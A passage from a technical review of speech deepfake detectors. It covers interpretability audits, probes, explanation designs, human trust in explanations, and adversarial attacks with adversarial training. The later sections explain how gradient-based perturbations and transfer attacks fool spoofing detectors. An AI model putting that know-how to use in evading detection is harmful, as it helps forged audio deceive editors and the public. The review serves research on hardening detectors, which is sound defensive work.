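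gap = Σⱼ (wⱼ − vⱼ)(bⱼ − sⱼ)

Here wⱼ and vⱼ are the weights of number j for "bona fide" and "spoofed", and bⱼ and sⱼ are that number's averages over genuine and spoofed clips. Adding up the terms within a block gives the block's share.

| | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| Total gap | 20.46 | 18.60 |
| Master nodes | 5.92 (29%) | 1.27 (7%) |
| Maximum over time | 0.36 (2%) | 6.42 (35%) |
| Both maxima together | 8% | 62% |
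| Both averages together | 63% | 31% |

The master nodes supply 29% of the evidence in AASIST, with 0.04% of its parameters, but 7% in SSL-AASIST. Someone who had audited only AASIST could have mistaken the 29% share for a general property of the architecture.

Repeating the analysis with other random seeds changed the shares very little. But the audit used one released version of each detector, so it does not show how much the shares would change if someone retrained AASIST from scratch. The shares also describe only the final layer. Earlier layers have already mixed information from different moments and frequencies, so a large share for the maximum over time does not identify a moment in the recording.

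### A probe that predicts well and changes nothing

A linear probe is a simple classifier that an analyst trains on the activity of one layer of a network. If the probe can separate genuine from spoofed clips, that layer contains information that distinguishes them, but the probe's weights don't necessarily show how the detector uses that information.

Gavin_Lee trained a probe on AASIST's frequency branch, using unaltered clips from ASVspoof 2019. The probe classified 98.8% of held-out clips correctly. Gavin_Lee also computed a cruder direction by subtracting the average activity for genuine clips from the average for spoofed ones. Adding this difference to the activity for genuine clips lowered the detector's probability of "bona fide" from 0.997 to 0.015. Subtracting it from the activity for spoofed clips raised the probability from 0.107 to 0.885.

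Instead pushing the activity for genuine clips along the probe's direction left the probability at 0.997, about the same as for a random direction. A push of the same size along the difference of averages lowered it to 0.033.

The probe's weights are roughly

w ≈ Σ⁻¹(μ_spoofed − μ_bona fide)

where the μ terms are the class averages and Σ records how the activity values vary together. A made-up case with two values shows how a good probe can point the wrong way. Suppose the first value is on average 1 higher in spoofed clips, the second does not differ between the classes, and the two are equally variable with a correlation of 0.9. The rest of the detector uses only their sum.

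The difference of averages is (1, 0), and adding it raises the sum by 1. The probe separates the classes better by subtracting most of the second value from the first, which cancels much of the variation the two values share. Its direction is therefore proportional to (1, −0.9), and a step of the same length along it raises the sum by only 0.07, so it barely affects the detector.

The problem does not show up in the angle between the two directions. In the made-up example their cosine is 0.74, which suggests close agreement. In AASIST it was 0.391, well above the average of 0.090 for random directions, yet the probe's direction had no effect.

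The result held in only some of the six combinations of detector, layer and test that the author counted as valid. The probe's direction had no effect in two of them. In three others it worked but was 1.8 to 2.5 times weaker than the difference of averages, and in SSL-AASIST's frequency branch neither direction changed the verdict. The author excluded SSL-AASIST's final embedding because even a random direction reversed the verdict there. The audit cites a similar 2023 finding about language models by Marks and Tegmark.

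The probe result weakens any explanation that assumes a detector uses the information found inside it, including Grinberg and colleagues' argument for ADDSegDiff.

The audit is one author's project, begun as part of a course on AI safety. It covers two detectors, and several of the interventions on SSL-AASIST used a single random seed. Gavin_Lee says that three answers out of nine are not an estimate of how often findings carry over in general. The audit does show that findings can fail to carry over even between detectors with the same back end and the same labelled training data.

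### Whether audio that satisfies one detector satisfies another

Comparing internal layers works only for detectors that share them. In *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, Kelly and Chockler (2026) compared detectors using only their inputs and outputs. For each clip, they searched for a sufficient signal, which is a minimal set of frequencies that is enough for a detector to return its original verdict with at least half its original confidence. They then gave this signal to other detectors and checked whether they returned the same verdict.

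The three spoofing detectors, SP1, SP2 and SP3, are versions of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on ASVspoof 2019. SP1, the largest, is 93% accurate, and the others reach 99%. The table shows how often each of the other two detectors accepted a signal, meaning it gave the same verdict.

| Signal sufficient for | Accepted on ASVspoof 2019 | Accepted on In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| SP1 | SP2 86%, SP3 78% | SP2 44%, SP3 27% |
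| SP2 | SP1 19%, SP3 88% | SP1 57%, SP3 54% |
| SP3 | SP1 35%, SP2 25% | SP1 67%, SP2 42% |

A detector guessing at random between two labels would accept half the signals, and six of the twelve transfer rates are below that. On ASVspoof 2019, the data used to train both SP1 and SP2, SP1 gave the opposite verdict on 81% of the signals that satisfied SP2. Kelly and Chockler note that signals transfer much more often between spoofing detectors than between music genre classifiers, where the rate is about 26%. But random guessing among ten genres would give only 10%, so the genre classifiers agree more than the raw comparison suggests.

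The researchers also searched for complete signals, which are enough on their own to produce the verdict and whose removal changes it. The other detectors accepted 66% to 86% of these signals on ASVspoof 2019 and 25% to 71% on In-the-Wild.

Removing SP1's complete signals from the In-the-Wild clips left speech that scored about 0.6 on a measure of intelligibility where 1 is best. Removing SP2's or SP3's complete signals left speech that scored 0.07 or less. SP1 therefore seems to depend on different frequencies from the other two, although this is hard to tell from its general accuracy.

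These experiments have two weaknesses. A clip may contain several sufficient signals, but the search returns only one, so if a second detector rejects that signal, the two may still use the same evidence on the full clip. The filtered audio is also unlike the training data, as Kelly and Chockler acknowledge. A detector that labels most strange audio "real" would accept signals from genuine clips and reject those from fakes, whatever it normally relies on. All three detectors classified near-silence as real, and the reported rates combine genuine and fake clips, so they do not show whether this happened.

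Agreement between detectors would not settle the question either, because they may share a shortcut. *AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for models that detect disease from poultry sounds, where several equally accurate models may all have learned to use ventilator hum. The method compares the maps of four models, then shifts each map in time by a random amount and measures the agreement again. It discounts agreement that survives the shifts, as agreement on a steady hum does. If the agreement disappears, as it does for a brief call, and removing the call also lowers the models' confidence, the method treats the call as a genuine sign.

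The test would work badly for spoofing detectors. A gap in the spectrum that a vocoder leaves throughout a clip is useful evidence, but the test would discount it as steady noise. The silence at the start of genuine ASVspoof 2019 clips is a shortcut, but it would probably pass because it always occurs at the same moment.

### The same detector on different recordings

The evidence a detector relies on can change from one recording to another, even when the detector stays the same. The detector in *Multi-Task Transformer for Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection via Formant Modeling* (2026) also predicts which frames are voiced (produced with vibrating vocal folds), so its developers could compare how much voiced and unvoiced frames contributed. It drew more on unvoiced parts when recordings came from outside its training domain, and for synthetic speech it relied heavily on them throughout.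 A faithful map should show such a shift, which a description based only on data from the training domain would miss.

Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Multi-Branch Anti-Spoofing Architectures* that the contributions of different parts of AASIST3, a later relative of AASIST, vary across the 13 attacks in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data. For attack A09, which the detector catches almost perfectly, branch B2 contributed most. For A18, where the EER is 28.6%, B1 contributed most, and the researchers conclude that the detector relies confidently on the wrong branch.

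The evidence is indirect because the Shapley values explain a second classifier, which was trained to recognise, from summaries of the activity of 14 components, which attack had produced a clip. The Shapley shares therefore show which components help to tell attacks apart, and AASIST3 may use those components differently when it decides whether a clip is genuine. The differences are also small. An equal share among six blocks would be 16.7%, and the largest shares for the 13 attacks ranged from about 19.5% to 26%. Gavin_Lee suggests auditing AASIST3 next, since interventions could test these shares.

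### Changing the map without changing the verdict

Someone can also alter a recording deliberately to change its explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises work on ReLU networks showing that a tiny perturbation can substantially alter a gradient-based map while leaving the prediction almost the same. The score of such a network is continuous and piecewise linear, but its gradient jumps from one linear piece to the next.

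A small change in the input can completely change a gradient map. Suppose a score equals the larger of two inputs. At inputs of 1.00 and 0.99, the map gives all the credit to the first. Raising the second input to 1.01 changes the score by only 0.01 but moves all the credit to the second. Both maps correctly describe how the score responds at their respective points, so an unstable map can still be faithful. Shapley values with a zero baseline barely change, from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.50 and 0.51. They have a different weakness, which is that a developer can train a discriminatory model whose LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

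Kitłowski and colleagues tested audio detectors in June 2026. They took 100 random recordings from SONICS, a data set for detecting machine-generated songs, and altered them in three ways while trying to preserve the verdict. One of the three was also designed to keep the changes inaudible. The researchers applied Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation to three models, all of which take spectrograms:

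- VGGish, a convolutional network
- the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST)
- SpecTTTra, a transformer built to follow long-range patterns in songs

The alterations spread out and displaced the highlighted regions while the predicted labels stayed the same. The paper ranks the nine combinations of model and alteration from 1, the easiest to manipulate, to 9. AST was the most fragile, with a mean rank of 3.00, followed by VGGish at 4.17. SpecTTTra was the most resistant at 7.83, close to the highest possible mean of 8. The paper concludes that attention-based models are easier to manipulate than convolutional ones, but SpecTTTra is attention-based and held up better than the convolutional VGGish. The ranks show only which maps moved more, and the paper gives no average for how far they moved.

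Sound quality stayed high on most of the computed measures. For the version designed to be inaudible, the medians on ViSQOL, a scale from 1 to 5, were 4.64 for AST, 4.15 for SpecTTTra and 4.89 for VGGish. The exception is PEAQ, which runs from 0 for an imperceptible change to −4 for a very annoying one. Its medians were −2.00 for AST, −2.55 for SpecTTTra and −0.41 for VGGish, so by that measure only the changes for VGGish were close to inaudible. PEAQ deserves some weight here because *Audio XAI Fragility* (Kitłowski, 2026), a plan for the project, assigned it to music and the measures PESQ and STOI to speech. The paper reports no listening test.

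The finding may carry over to speech, since many speech detectors contain the same kinds of layers and analysts use Grad-CAM on them too, but it is unclear how easily. Dense songs, such as rock and electronic music, were the easiest to manipulate because they have more sound to hide a change. A voice message with pauses is probably closer to the hardest recordings, which were sparse, with frequent silences and large differences in loudness. Unlike the leading spoofing detectors, none of the three models uses a pretrained speech encoder. The project plan included a speech data set, Speech Commands, but the paper reports results only for songs.

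## Detectors built to give their own reasons

Post-hoc attribution maps can attribute a detector's score to evidence it never used. Developers can avoid this by building a detector that computes its score from the quantities shown as its explanation. Negroni and colleagues argue for this approach in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*.

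Such a design guarantees that the displayed numbers went into the score, but the numbers may not mean what their labels suggest. Suppose a detector adds the output of a component labelled "breathing" to its score. An analyst can see exactly how much that output contributed to the verdict on the politician's message. But if the developer trained the component only through the final verdict, it could have learned any feature that separates genuine clips from fakes, such as the length of the pauses in which people breathe. Someone therefore has to test whether the component responds to the breaths themselves, for example by removing them and checking whether its output changes.

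Some developers use "explainable by design" loosely. *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* (2026) describes a small convolutional network whose inputs are filter coefficients that predict the signal from its past values. These inputs are easier to interpret than a learned embedding, but the explanation is a Grad-CAM map, which has the usual weaknesses of such maps.

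### A layer that marks the telling frames

An early design came from Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interpretable Temporal Class Activation Representation for Audio Spoofing Detection*. Their detector fine-tunes XLS-R and reduces each 20-millisecond frame to 128 numbers, called channels. An extra row summarises the whole clip. If S is the resulting table of frames by channels, the detector computes the importance of each channel for class k as

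Aₖ = WₖᵀS

where Wₖ holds one learned weight for each position in the clip. A first classifier turns these values into a score for each class. The detector then multiplies S by channel weights derived from Aₖ and by the class scores. The result is the temporal class activation, which an analyst can plot over time. A second classifier averages it over the frames and makes its own prediction. During training, the errors of the first classifier count for 30% of the loss and those of the second for 70%.

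The detector had an EER of 0.51% on ASVspoof 2019 LA, compared with 0.83% for AASIST and 1.08% and 1.28% for two other detectors built on wav2vec 2.0. Much of this accuracy came from training the detector to distinguish genuine, synthesised and converted speech. When Li and Zhang used only "genuine" and "spoofed" as labels, the EER was 4.26%, mainly because the detector missed converted speech.

The maps also show which class each frame supports. For attacks A13 to A15, which convert a synthetic voice into the target's, the maps marked the speech as synthesised. Li and Zhang take this as a sign that the detector recognised the original source. They showed maps for selected clips and did not remove the highlighted frames to test whether the detector's decision changed.

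The map is part of the computation, but another layer sets how much each channel counts, so a bright frame may have had little effect on the score. The weights Wₖ also apply to fixed positions in a four-second window, so training on ASVspoof 2019 could favour the opening moments, where genuine clips tend to be silent.

### One row for each speech sound

Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen, in *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, tried to build a detector whose verdict divides into contributions from speech sounds. They start from a formula for the probability that a clip is spoofed:

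P(spoofed) = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(spoofed, given that the sound is i)

Here wᵢ is the probability that the sound is i. Suppose a frame is a vowel with probability 0.7, a "p" with probability 0.2 and a pause with probability 0.1, and their spoof probabilities are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. The total is 0.07 + 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.30. The "p" contributes most, although the frame is probably a vowel.

The formula assumes that the phone recogniser's probabilities are sufficient to identify the sound, that its mistakes carry no extra evidence of spoofing, and that genuine and fake speech contain each sound equally often. Chhibber and colleagues checked the last assumption on the ASVspoof 2019 training data, where no sound's frequency differed by more than about 0.0035 between the classes.

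The detector first trims the silence, then runs two frozen networks. XLS-R encodes the sound of each frame, and a phone recogniser gives probabilities for 61 phones, including pauses and closures. A cross-attention layer has one query for each phone. Each query collects a weighted mixture of the XLS-R frames, producing a table with 61 rows. The detector gives each row a weight, which serves as the explanation, then adds up the weighted rows and passes the result to a classifier.

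The published equations do not tie a row to its label, however. The query for phone m is

Qₘ = Pₘ + c

where Pₘ is a learned vector and c comes from the recogniser's probabilities averaged over the clip. The vector c is the same for all 61 queries, and no information about when each phone occurs reaches the attention layer. If someone swapped the learned vectors for "s" and "a", the two rows would change places and every score would stay the same. Training therefore cannot favour the correct labelling, and the row called "s" may draw on any part of the recording. The weights also come from the rows themselves rather than from the recogniser, so they do not measure whether a phone is present.

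The experiments are consistent with every row drawing on the whole clip. Chhibber and colleagues trained seven versions of the model, each restricted to one group of sounds. The version limited to "ch" and "j", two fairly uncommon sounds, had an EER of 7.02% on ASVspoof 2019, slightly better than the full model's 7.46%. All seven had EERs between 6.6% and 8.2%, although they used eight attention heads and the full model used one. In two examples from ASVspoof 5, every group of sounds gave nearly the same evidence: zero for the genuine clip and above 0.95 for the fake.

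The researchers conclude from the rankings that stops, fricatives and other sounds that synthesisers reproduce badly matter most, and vowels least. This resembles some phoneme-level findings on opaque detectors. But "ch" and "j" ranked low on a small single-speaker data set and near the top on ASVspoof 2019. The researchers used one fixed random seed. Retraining with several would show whether the rankings depend on the sounds or on the model's starting values.

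The table compares each design with opaque detectors. The phoneme figures are for the version with learned row weights, and the baseline for that version is the same frozen XLS-R with ordinary self-attention.

| Design | Test data | EER | Opaque detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation | ASVspoof 2019 LA | 0.51% | 0.83% to 1.28% |
| Phoneme rows | ASVspoof 2019 LA | 7.46% | 6.95% |
| Phoneme rows | ASVspoof 5 | 9.83% | 8.76% |
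| Artefact experts | ASVspoof 2019, synthesised speech only | 19.76% | no direct comparison |

The figures in the class activation and phoneme rows are not comparable, because Li and Zhang fine-tuned their encoder and do not mention trimming silence. Leaving silence in makes ASVspoof 2019 much easier. *Explainability by Design* (2026), a study of tracing fake speech to its generator, notes that simple interpretable models often underperform, and the last row is a clear example.

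### Experts for named artefacts

Negroni and colleagues tied their components more firmly to their labels. Each of five small "expert" networks looks for one artefact: an inconsistent pitch contour, an oversmoothed spectrum, degraded phase, inconsistent energy, or the narrow tones that some neural vocoders add. The researchers trained the experts without synthetic speech, by damaging a copy of each genuine recording in one specific way. For the energy expert, for example, they turned down a short stretch, and for the phase expert they discarded the phase and reconstructed it crudely. Each expert learned to tell the damaged copy from the original, and because the two differ only in the damage, it had little else to learn.

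They tested each expert on an ASVspoof 2019 attack likely to contain its artefact. The phase and smoothing experts had EERs of 6.24% and 6.62%. The other experts' EERs ranged from 22.86% to 29.38%, and the pitch expert had the highest.

The experts' raw scores are on different scales, so the researchers convert them into log-likelihood ratios. Such a ratio is the logarithm of how many times more probable the expert's score is for spoofed speech than for genuine speech. The conversion assumes that an expert's scores follow bell curves of equal width for the two classes. If μ_f and μ_r are the average scores for fake and real speech and σ is the width, then a score s becomes

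ℓ = as + b, with a = (μ_f − μ_r)/σ² and b = −a(μ_f + μ_r)/2

With averages of 0.7 and 0.3 and a width of 0.5, a is 1.6 and b is −0.8, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.64. A score of 0.5, halfway between the averages, becomes 0 and is evidence for neither side.

Log-likelihood ratios from independent experts add up. Suppose the phase expert gives the politician's message +1.2 for "spoofed" and the energy expert gives −0.4. The sum is 0.8, and e^0.8 is about 2.2, so the evidence multiplies the odds of a spoof by 2.2. If one message in a hundred is fake, the prior odds are 1 to 99:

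posterior odds = 2.2 × 1/99 ≈ 0.022

The probability of a spoof is therefore about 2.2%. With prior odds of 1 to 1, the same evidence would give 69%. With prior odds of 1 to 99, the sum must exceed 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, for a spoof to be more likely than not. Negroni and colleagues cite a forensic convention in which the examiner reports the ratio and the court sets the threshold. The newspaper could report that the phase counted towards a fake and the energy slightly against it, but not that the message was probably fake.

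Adding the ratios is wrong if the experts respond to the same trace. The second expert should contribute only what its score adds once the first expert's score is known:

ℓ = log [p(s₁ | spoofed) / p(s₁ | genuine)] + log [p(s₂ | s₁, spoofed) / p(s₂ | s₁, genuine)]

Suppose a single vocoder fault makes two experts each output +1.2, and the second output always follows from the first. The second output then adds no evidence, so the odds should be multiplied by 3.3. Adding the two scores gives 2.4, which multiplies the odds by 11 and makes the probability in the example 10% instead of 3.2%. Negroni and colleagues call independence a practical approximation. Some of their attacks activated several experts at once, which could mean several faults or one fault counted several times.

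Summing the ratios gave an EER of 19.76% on ASVspoof 2019, better than the 22.22% from using the largest single ratio and the 21.54% from a learned weighting. However, the scale did not transfer well to newer data. The totals below add up the experts' average ratios, and a positive number supports "spoofed". SpoofCeleb is a data set of speech recorded in uncontrolled conditions, with fakes.

| Data set | Genuine clips | Fake clips |
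|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | −1.07 | +0.94 |
| ASVspoof 5 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| SpoofCeleb | −1.20 | −0.43 |

The researchers calibrated the experts on three of the 2019 attacks, which are also in the first row. On SpoofCeleb, the average total for fakes supports "genuine". The smoothing expert gave genuine SpoofCeleb clips more evidence of spoofing (+0.31) than the fakes (+0.24). It may well have measured smoothness correctly, but smoothness was not a sign of synthesis in that dataset.

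Adding the researchers' silence-duration expert lowered the EER on ASVspoof 2019 from 19.76% to about 12%. Because the detector sums its experts' outputs, an analyst can see how much of a verdict comes from this silence shortcut and can remove that expert without retraining the others.

### Reasons in words

A newspaper could use a written explanation more easily than a list of ratios. In *Towards Robust Speech Deepfake Detection via Human-Inspired Reasoning*, Dvirniak, Kushnir and colleagues (2026) trained an audio language model to write its reasons before its verdict. To produce the training data, 37 annotators judged English and Russian recordings and explained their choices, making 124,410 annotations of 41,414 clips. They also picked reasons for suspicion from a list of 14, such as unnatural pauses or unusual intonation.

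On 20,000 clips from ASVspoof 5, the language model had an equal error rate of 13.2% when it gave verdicts without reasons, compared with 15.7% for a wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST detector. The model classified 94.5% of clips correctly when trained on labels alone and 92.9% when trained to give reasons. Reinforcement learning raised the second figure to 93.6%.

The model writes its reasons before its verdict, so the reasons are part of the computation, as in the designs above. But Dvirniak and colleagues warn that the model can write fluent reasons that do not match the audio. The human reasons it learned from are also noisy, with agreement between annotators on individual reasons ranging from 0.05 to 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers discarded every annotation with a wrong verdict, so the only fakes the model learned from were ones that somebody had recognised by ear. It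 often described fakes from newer high-quality synthesisers as genuine speech.

Li and colleagues instead based the explanations on attribution evidence, without training a language model. They used PartialSpoof and three pretrained detectors. One language model converted the detectors' attribution maps into time and frequency ranges, and another wrote the explanation from those ranges, the recording and the three acoustic features with the highest SHAP values. The published data set has about 65,000 explanations, all for fakes that every detector classified correctly. It therefore has no explanations of false alarms, the errors an editor would most need to recognise.

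Listeners rated explanations written with one detector's full set of maps 3.55 out of 5 for specificity, compared with 1.90 for those written from the sound alone, and also rated them higher for correctness and support. The maps also helped to locate the fake passage. The share of time ranges lying entirely inside it rose from 4.9% to 49.2%, although the average overlap fell slightly, to 0.242.

Listeners' preferences did not follow accuracy. They most often preferred explanations based on maps from all three detectors, but only 29.5% of those explanations placed the time range inside the fake stretch.

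In *SEAR*, Wan, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested six audio language models on their verdicts and on their ability to identify and measure acoustic evidence. They found a clear gap between plausible rationales and verifiable evidence. Giving a model a fixed set of acoustic measurements improved its verdicts and rationales, but misleading measurements worsened its detection.

### Whether explanations help people decide

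No published experiment appears to have tested whether an explanation from a speech detector improves people's decisions. The listeners in Li and colleagues' study knew the clips were fake, so they had nothing to decide. In November 2026, *Fooling the Mind Twice*, a study of how people judge audiovisual deepfakes, still listed detector probabilities and explanatory feedback as subjects for future research.

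People need help telling fake speech from genuine speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people, who recognised 71.2% of fake clips and 64.1% of genuine ones. A detector used for comparison was right more than 94.5% of the time. Listeners' accuracy on fakes had barely changed since 2021, but their accuracy on genuine speech had fallen from 72.7%. Listeners who already distrust genuine recordings might distrust them more if a detector wrongly pointed to an "odd" vowel.

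In the closest experiment, reported in *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026), 381 UK residents judged possible deepfake images of faces online with AI advice. Visual explanations made them more accurate and more trusting, but no better at telling when to follow the advice. They often accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice.

Written explanations can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which did not involve audio, users became worse at spotting a language model's wrong answers as its explanations became more convincing. Explanations that gave reasons both for and against an answer did better. Among users who found them helpful, accuracy was highest and false trust lowest. A speech detector could present its evidence in the same way, as the artefact experts do with their positive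 and negative ratios. An experiment to test whether this helps would have to give some listeners only the score and others the score with its explanation, and include enough clips that the detector gets wrong.

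## How adversarial training works and what it has gained

An explanation of a detector's verdict is of little use to an editor if the verdict is wrong, and whoever forged the politician's message may have added an adversarial perturbation to fool the detector. Adversarial training is meant to make the detector harder to fool in this way.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, were the first to try these attacks on spoofing detectors. They wrote the attacker's problem as

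maximise Loss(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the recording or its spectrogram, y is the correct label, and δ is the perturbation. The attacker cannot change the detector's parameters, θ. Ordinary training minimizes the loss, which is large when the detector is confidently wrong. The budget, ε, limits how much any single value of x can change, though some attacks limit the total energy of δ instead.

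The researchers perturbed spectrograms, converted them back into sound and ran the detectors on the result. The EER of their largest LCNN rose from 3.9% to 93.1%. They also played 50 pairs of original and altered clips to five listeners, who had to say which clip in each pair matched a third. The listeners were right 48.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

### Why a computed change beats noise

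A detector simple enough to work out by hand shows why so small a change can do so much. Its score is a weighted sum of the samples in a four-second clip:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄₀₀₀x₆₄₀₀₀

Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each sample lies between −1 and 1. The attacker may change every sample by 0.005, which is 0.25% of that range.

If the attacker raises the samples with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, each change adds 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 to the score, and 64,000 of them add 3.2. With random noise of the same size, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of samples, and here it is √64,000 × 0.00005, or about 0.013.

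Choosing the signs therefore makes the perturbation 253 times as effective as random noise. To shift the score by 3.2, random noise would typically have to change each sample by about 1.26, which is louder than the loudest possible recording. The advantage grows with the length of the input, and for a one-second clip it would be a factor of 126.

The attacker needs only the sign of each weight, and a linear detector's weights are its gradient. Real detectors are not linear, but the gradient still predicts well how they respond to small changes in the input. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) tested AASIST against an attacker with the same budget of 0.005 per sample, and the detector's EER rose from 1.17% to 61.92%.

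### The training loop

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small even after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker's problem is now nested inside the developer's. Solving both exactly is out of reach for a neural network, so training alternates between them:

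1. Take a batch of labelled clips and hold the detector fixed.
2. Compute a perturbation for each clip that raises the loss, within the budget.
3. Update the detector so that it gives the perturbed clips their correct labels.
4. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations against the updated detector.

The last step distinguishes adversarial training from adding a set of attacked clips to the training data. A perturbation computed against an earlier version of the detector exploits that version's weaknesses, and the detector can learn to handle it while developing new weaknesses.

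In the second step, the developer can move every value by the full budget at once, in the direction of the sign of its gradient. For a linear detector, this is the worst possible perturbation within the budget. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the values move, so the developer can instead take several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and pulling back any value that has moved beyond the budget. This method is called projected gradient descent. At the largest budget that Liu and colleagues tried, the one-step method raised the LCNN's EER to 48.5%, while projected gradient descent raised it to the 93.1% given above.

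Each extra step needs another forward and backward pass through the detector. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the added computation for a detector built on Whisper, a speech recogniser pretrained on 680,000 hours of audio.

| Steps per perturbation | Added training time | EER on unaltered clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | none | 0.95% |
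| 1 | about 25% | 1.02% |
| 3 | about 70% | 0.89% |
| 5 | about 115% | 0.87% |
| 10 | about 220% | 0.86% |

The researchers chose five steps because ten almost doubled the added training time for a gain of 0.01 points. They say one step gave a poor result because one-step training is unstable. The extra steps are used only in training, so the finished detector runs as fast as before.

### The first hardened detectors

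Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) were among the first to apply this loop to spoofing detectors, in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*. They trained two convolutional networks that take spectrograms, a squeeze-and-excitation network (SENet) and a network modelled on the image classifier VGG. Both were trained first on unaltered ASVspoof 2019 LA clips, then on clips perturbed in ten iterative steps. The figures are shares of clips classified correctly.

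| | SENet | VGG |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered clips, before adversarial training | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| Perturbed clips, before | 48.32% | 37.06% |
| Unaltered clips, after | 99.75% | 99.99% |
| Perturbed clips, after | 92.40% | 98.60% |

These results suggested that detectors could gain robustness with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but the test was easy. Wu and colleagues tested on the development part of the data set, whose fakes come from the same synthesis and conversion systems as the training clips. They chose it to keep the two sets similar and left fakes from other systems to future work. They also tested with the same attack and settings they had used in training.

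The attack changed the spectrogram features directly, and the paper does not describe converting them back into sound, which Liu and colleagues did. The conversion matters because a spectrogram's windows overlap, so neighbouring values in a real recording must be consistent. Some perturbed spectrograms match no possible sound, so an attacker would lose part of the change when converting them to audio.

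Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a program that called every clip in the full development set spoofed would be right 89.7% of the time, and no perturbation could change its answers. SENet's 92.40% is less than three points above that. Its accuracy on unaltered clips shows that it did not call every clip spoofed, but its errors on the perturbed clips would be enough to include about three quarters of the genuine ones. VGG's 98.60% is much harder to explain by a tendency to call clips spoofed.

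Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, used a harder test. They combined three data sets with fakes from more than 100 generation methods, and they perturbed the audio itself. They used a one-step attack, an iterative attack, and FAB (fast adaptive boundary), which searches for the smallest change that crosses the detector's decision boundary. Ten volunteers rated the altered clips, and the researchers used the ratings to choose three strengths for each attack. People could not hear the change at the weakest strength, and the other two allowed slight background noise.

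Before adversarial training, LCNN had an EER of 2.27% on unattacked audio and an average of 78.7% over nine white-box attacks, which used full access to the detector. Doubling the attack budget made the one-step attack weaker, lowering the EER from 81.3% to 70.7%, probably because the gradient at the original clip poorly predicts the effect of larger changes.

Training against a single attack can leave a detector open to others, and the attacks differ in how hard they are to learn. Kawa and colleagues therefore drew an attack at random for each training step, or no attack, and adjusted the probabilities as training went on. After a step with attack i, its weight becomes

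wᵢ ← 0.2 × min(loss, 1) + 0.8 × wᵢ

The loss is the detector's loss on that step, so an attack that still misleads the detector gains weight. The method then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and averages them with a fixed set that gives a third of the weight to unaltered clips and splits the rest equally among the attacks.

With three attacks, for example, unaltered clips start at 33% and each attack at 22%. If the first attack produces a loss of 0.9, its new weight is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.36. After rescaling and averaging, training uses that attack 27% of the time and the other two 21% each. If the loss had been 0.05, its share would have fallen to 21%. The averaging keeps every attack in training and unaltered clips in at least a sixth of the steps.

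Those safeguards mattered more than favouring hard attacks. Kawa and colleagues compared the full schedule with purely random choice and with two simpler versions of the schedule, and the full schedule was clearly the best. The version that followed the latest loss without smoothing did worse than random choice, because the high losses early in training concentrated it on one or a few attacks. The version with smoothing but no fixed share for unaltered clips was only slightly better than random.

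After ten more epochs of training with this schedule, LCNN's average EER under the white-box attacks was 12.5%. Its EER on unaltered clips had risen to 8.82%, almost four times the original.

### Why some attacks worked better on the hardened detector

Kawa and colleagues also tried transfer attacks, which are computed on one detector and used on another. They attacked LCNN with perturbations from SpecRNet, a small network that uses the same kind of features, and from RawNet3, which is more than 30 times as large as LCNN and takes the raw waveform. Nine of the 18 attacks did worse against the hardened detector than against the original, and the other nine did better. The table shows a selection.

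| Perturbation computed on | Attack | LCNN's EER before | LCNN's EER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRNet | iterative, strongest | 29.1% | 14.3% |
| SpecRNet | one-step, weakest | 25.0% | 14.7% |
| RawNet3 | one-step, strongest | 13.5% | 10.9% |
| SpecRNet | FAB, weakest | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| RawNet3 | iterative, weakest | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| RawNet3 | FAB, all strengths | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| none | unaltered clips | 2.3% | 8.8% |

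Before adversarial training, FAB perturbations computed on RawNet3 barely affected LCNN, whose EER was 2.28% with them and practically the same without them. FAB stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary of the detector it is computed on, and there is no evidence that this small change also crosses LCNN's. After training, LCNN's EER is about 9% on both these clips and unaltered ones. The perturbations still have little effect, but the detector has become worse at telling genuine speech from fake.

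The same explanation fits all 18 attacks. Hardening raised the EER for every attack where the original detector's EER was below 10% and lowered it for every attack where it was above 12%. The hardened detector starts with a higher error rate than the original, but its error rate rises less steeply under attack.

### The price on unaltered recordings

The linear detector shows how such a drawback can arise. An attacker who changes every sample by ε can lower the correct answer's score by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, which is 0.005 × 640 = 3.2 for the weights above. Adversarial training therefore favors a cue only if it adds more to that score than its weights let the attacker subtract.

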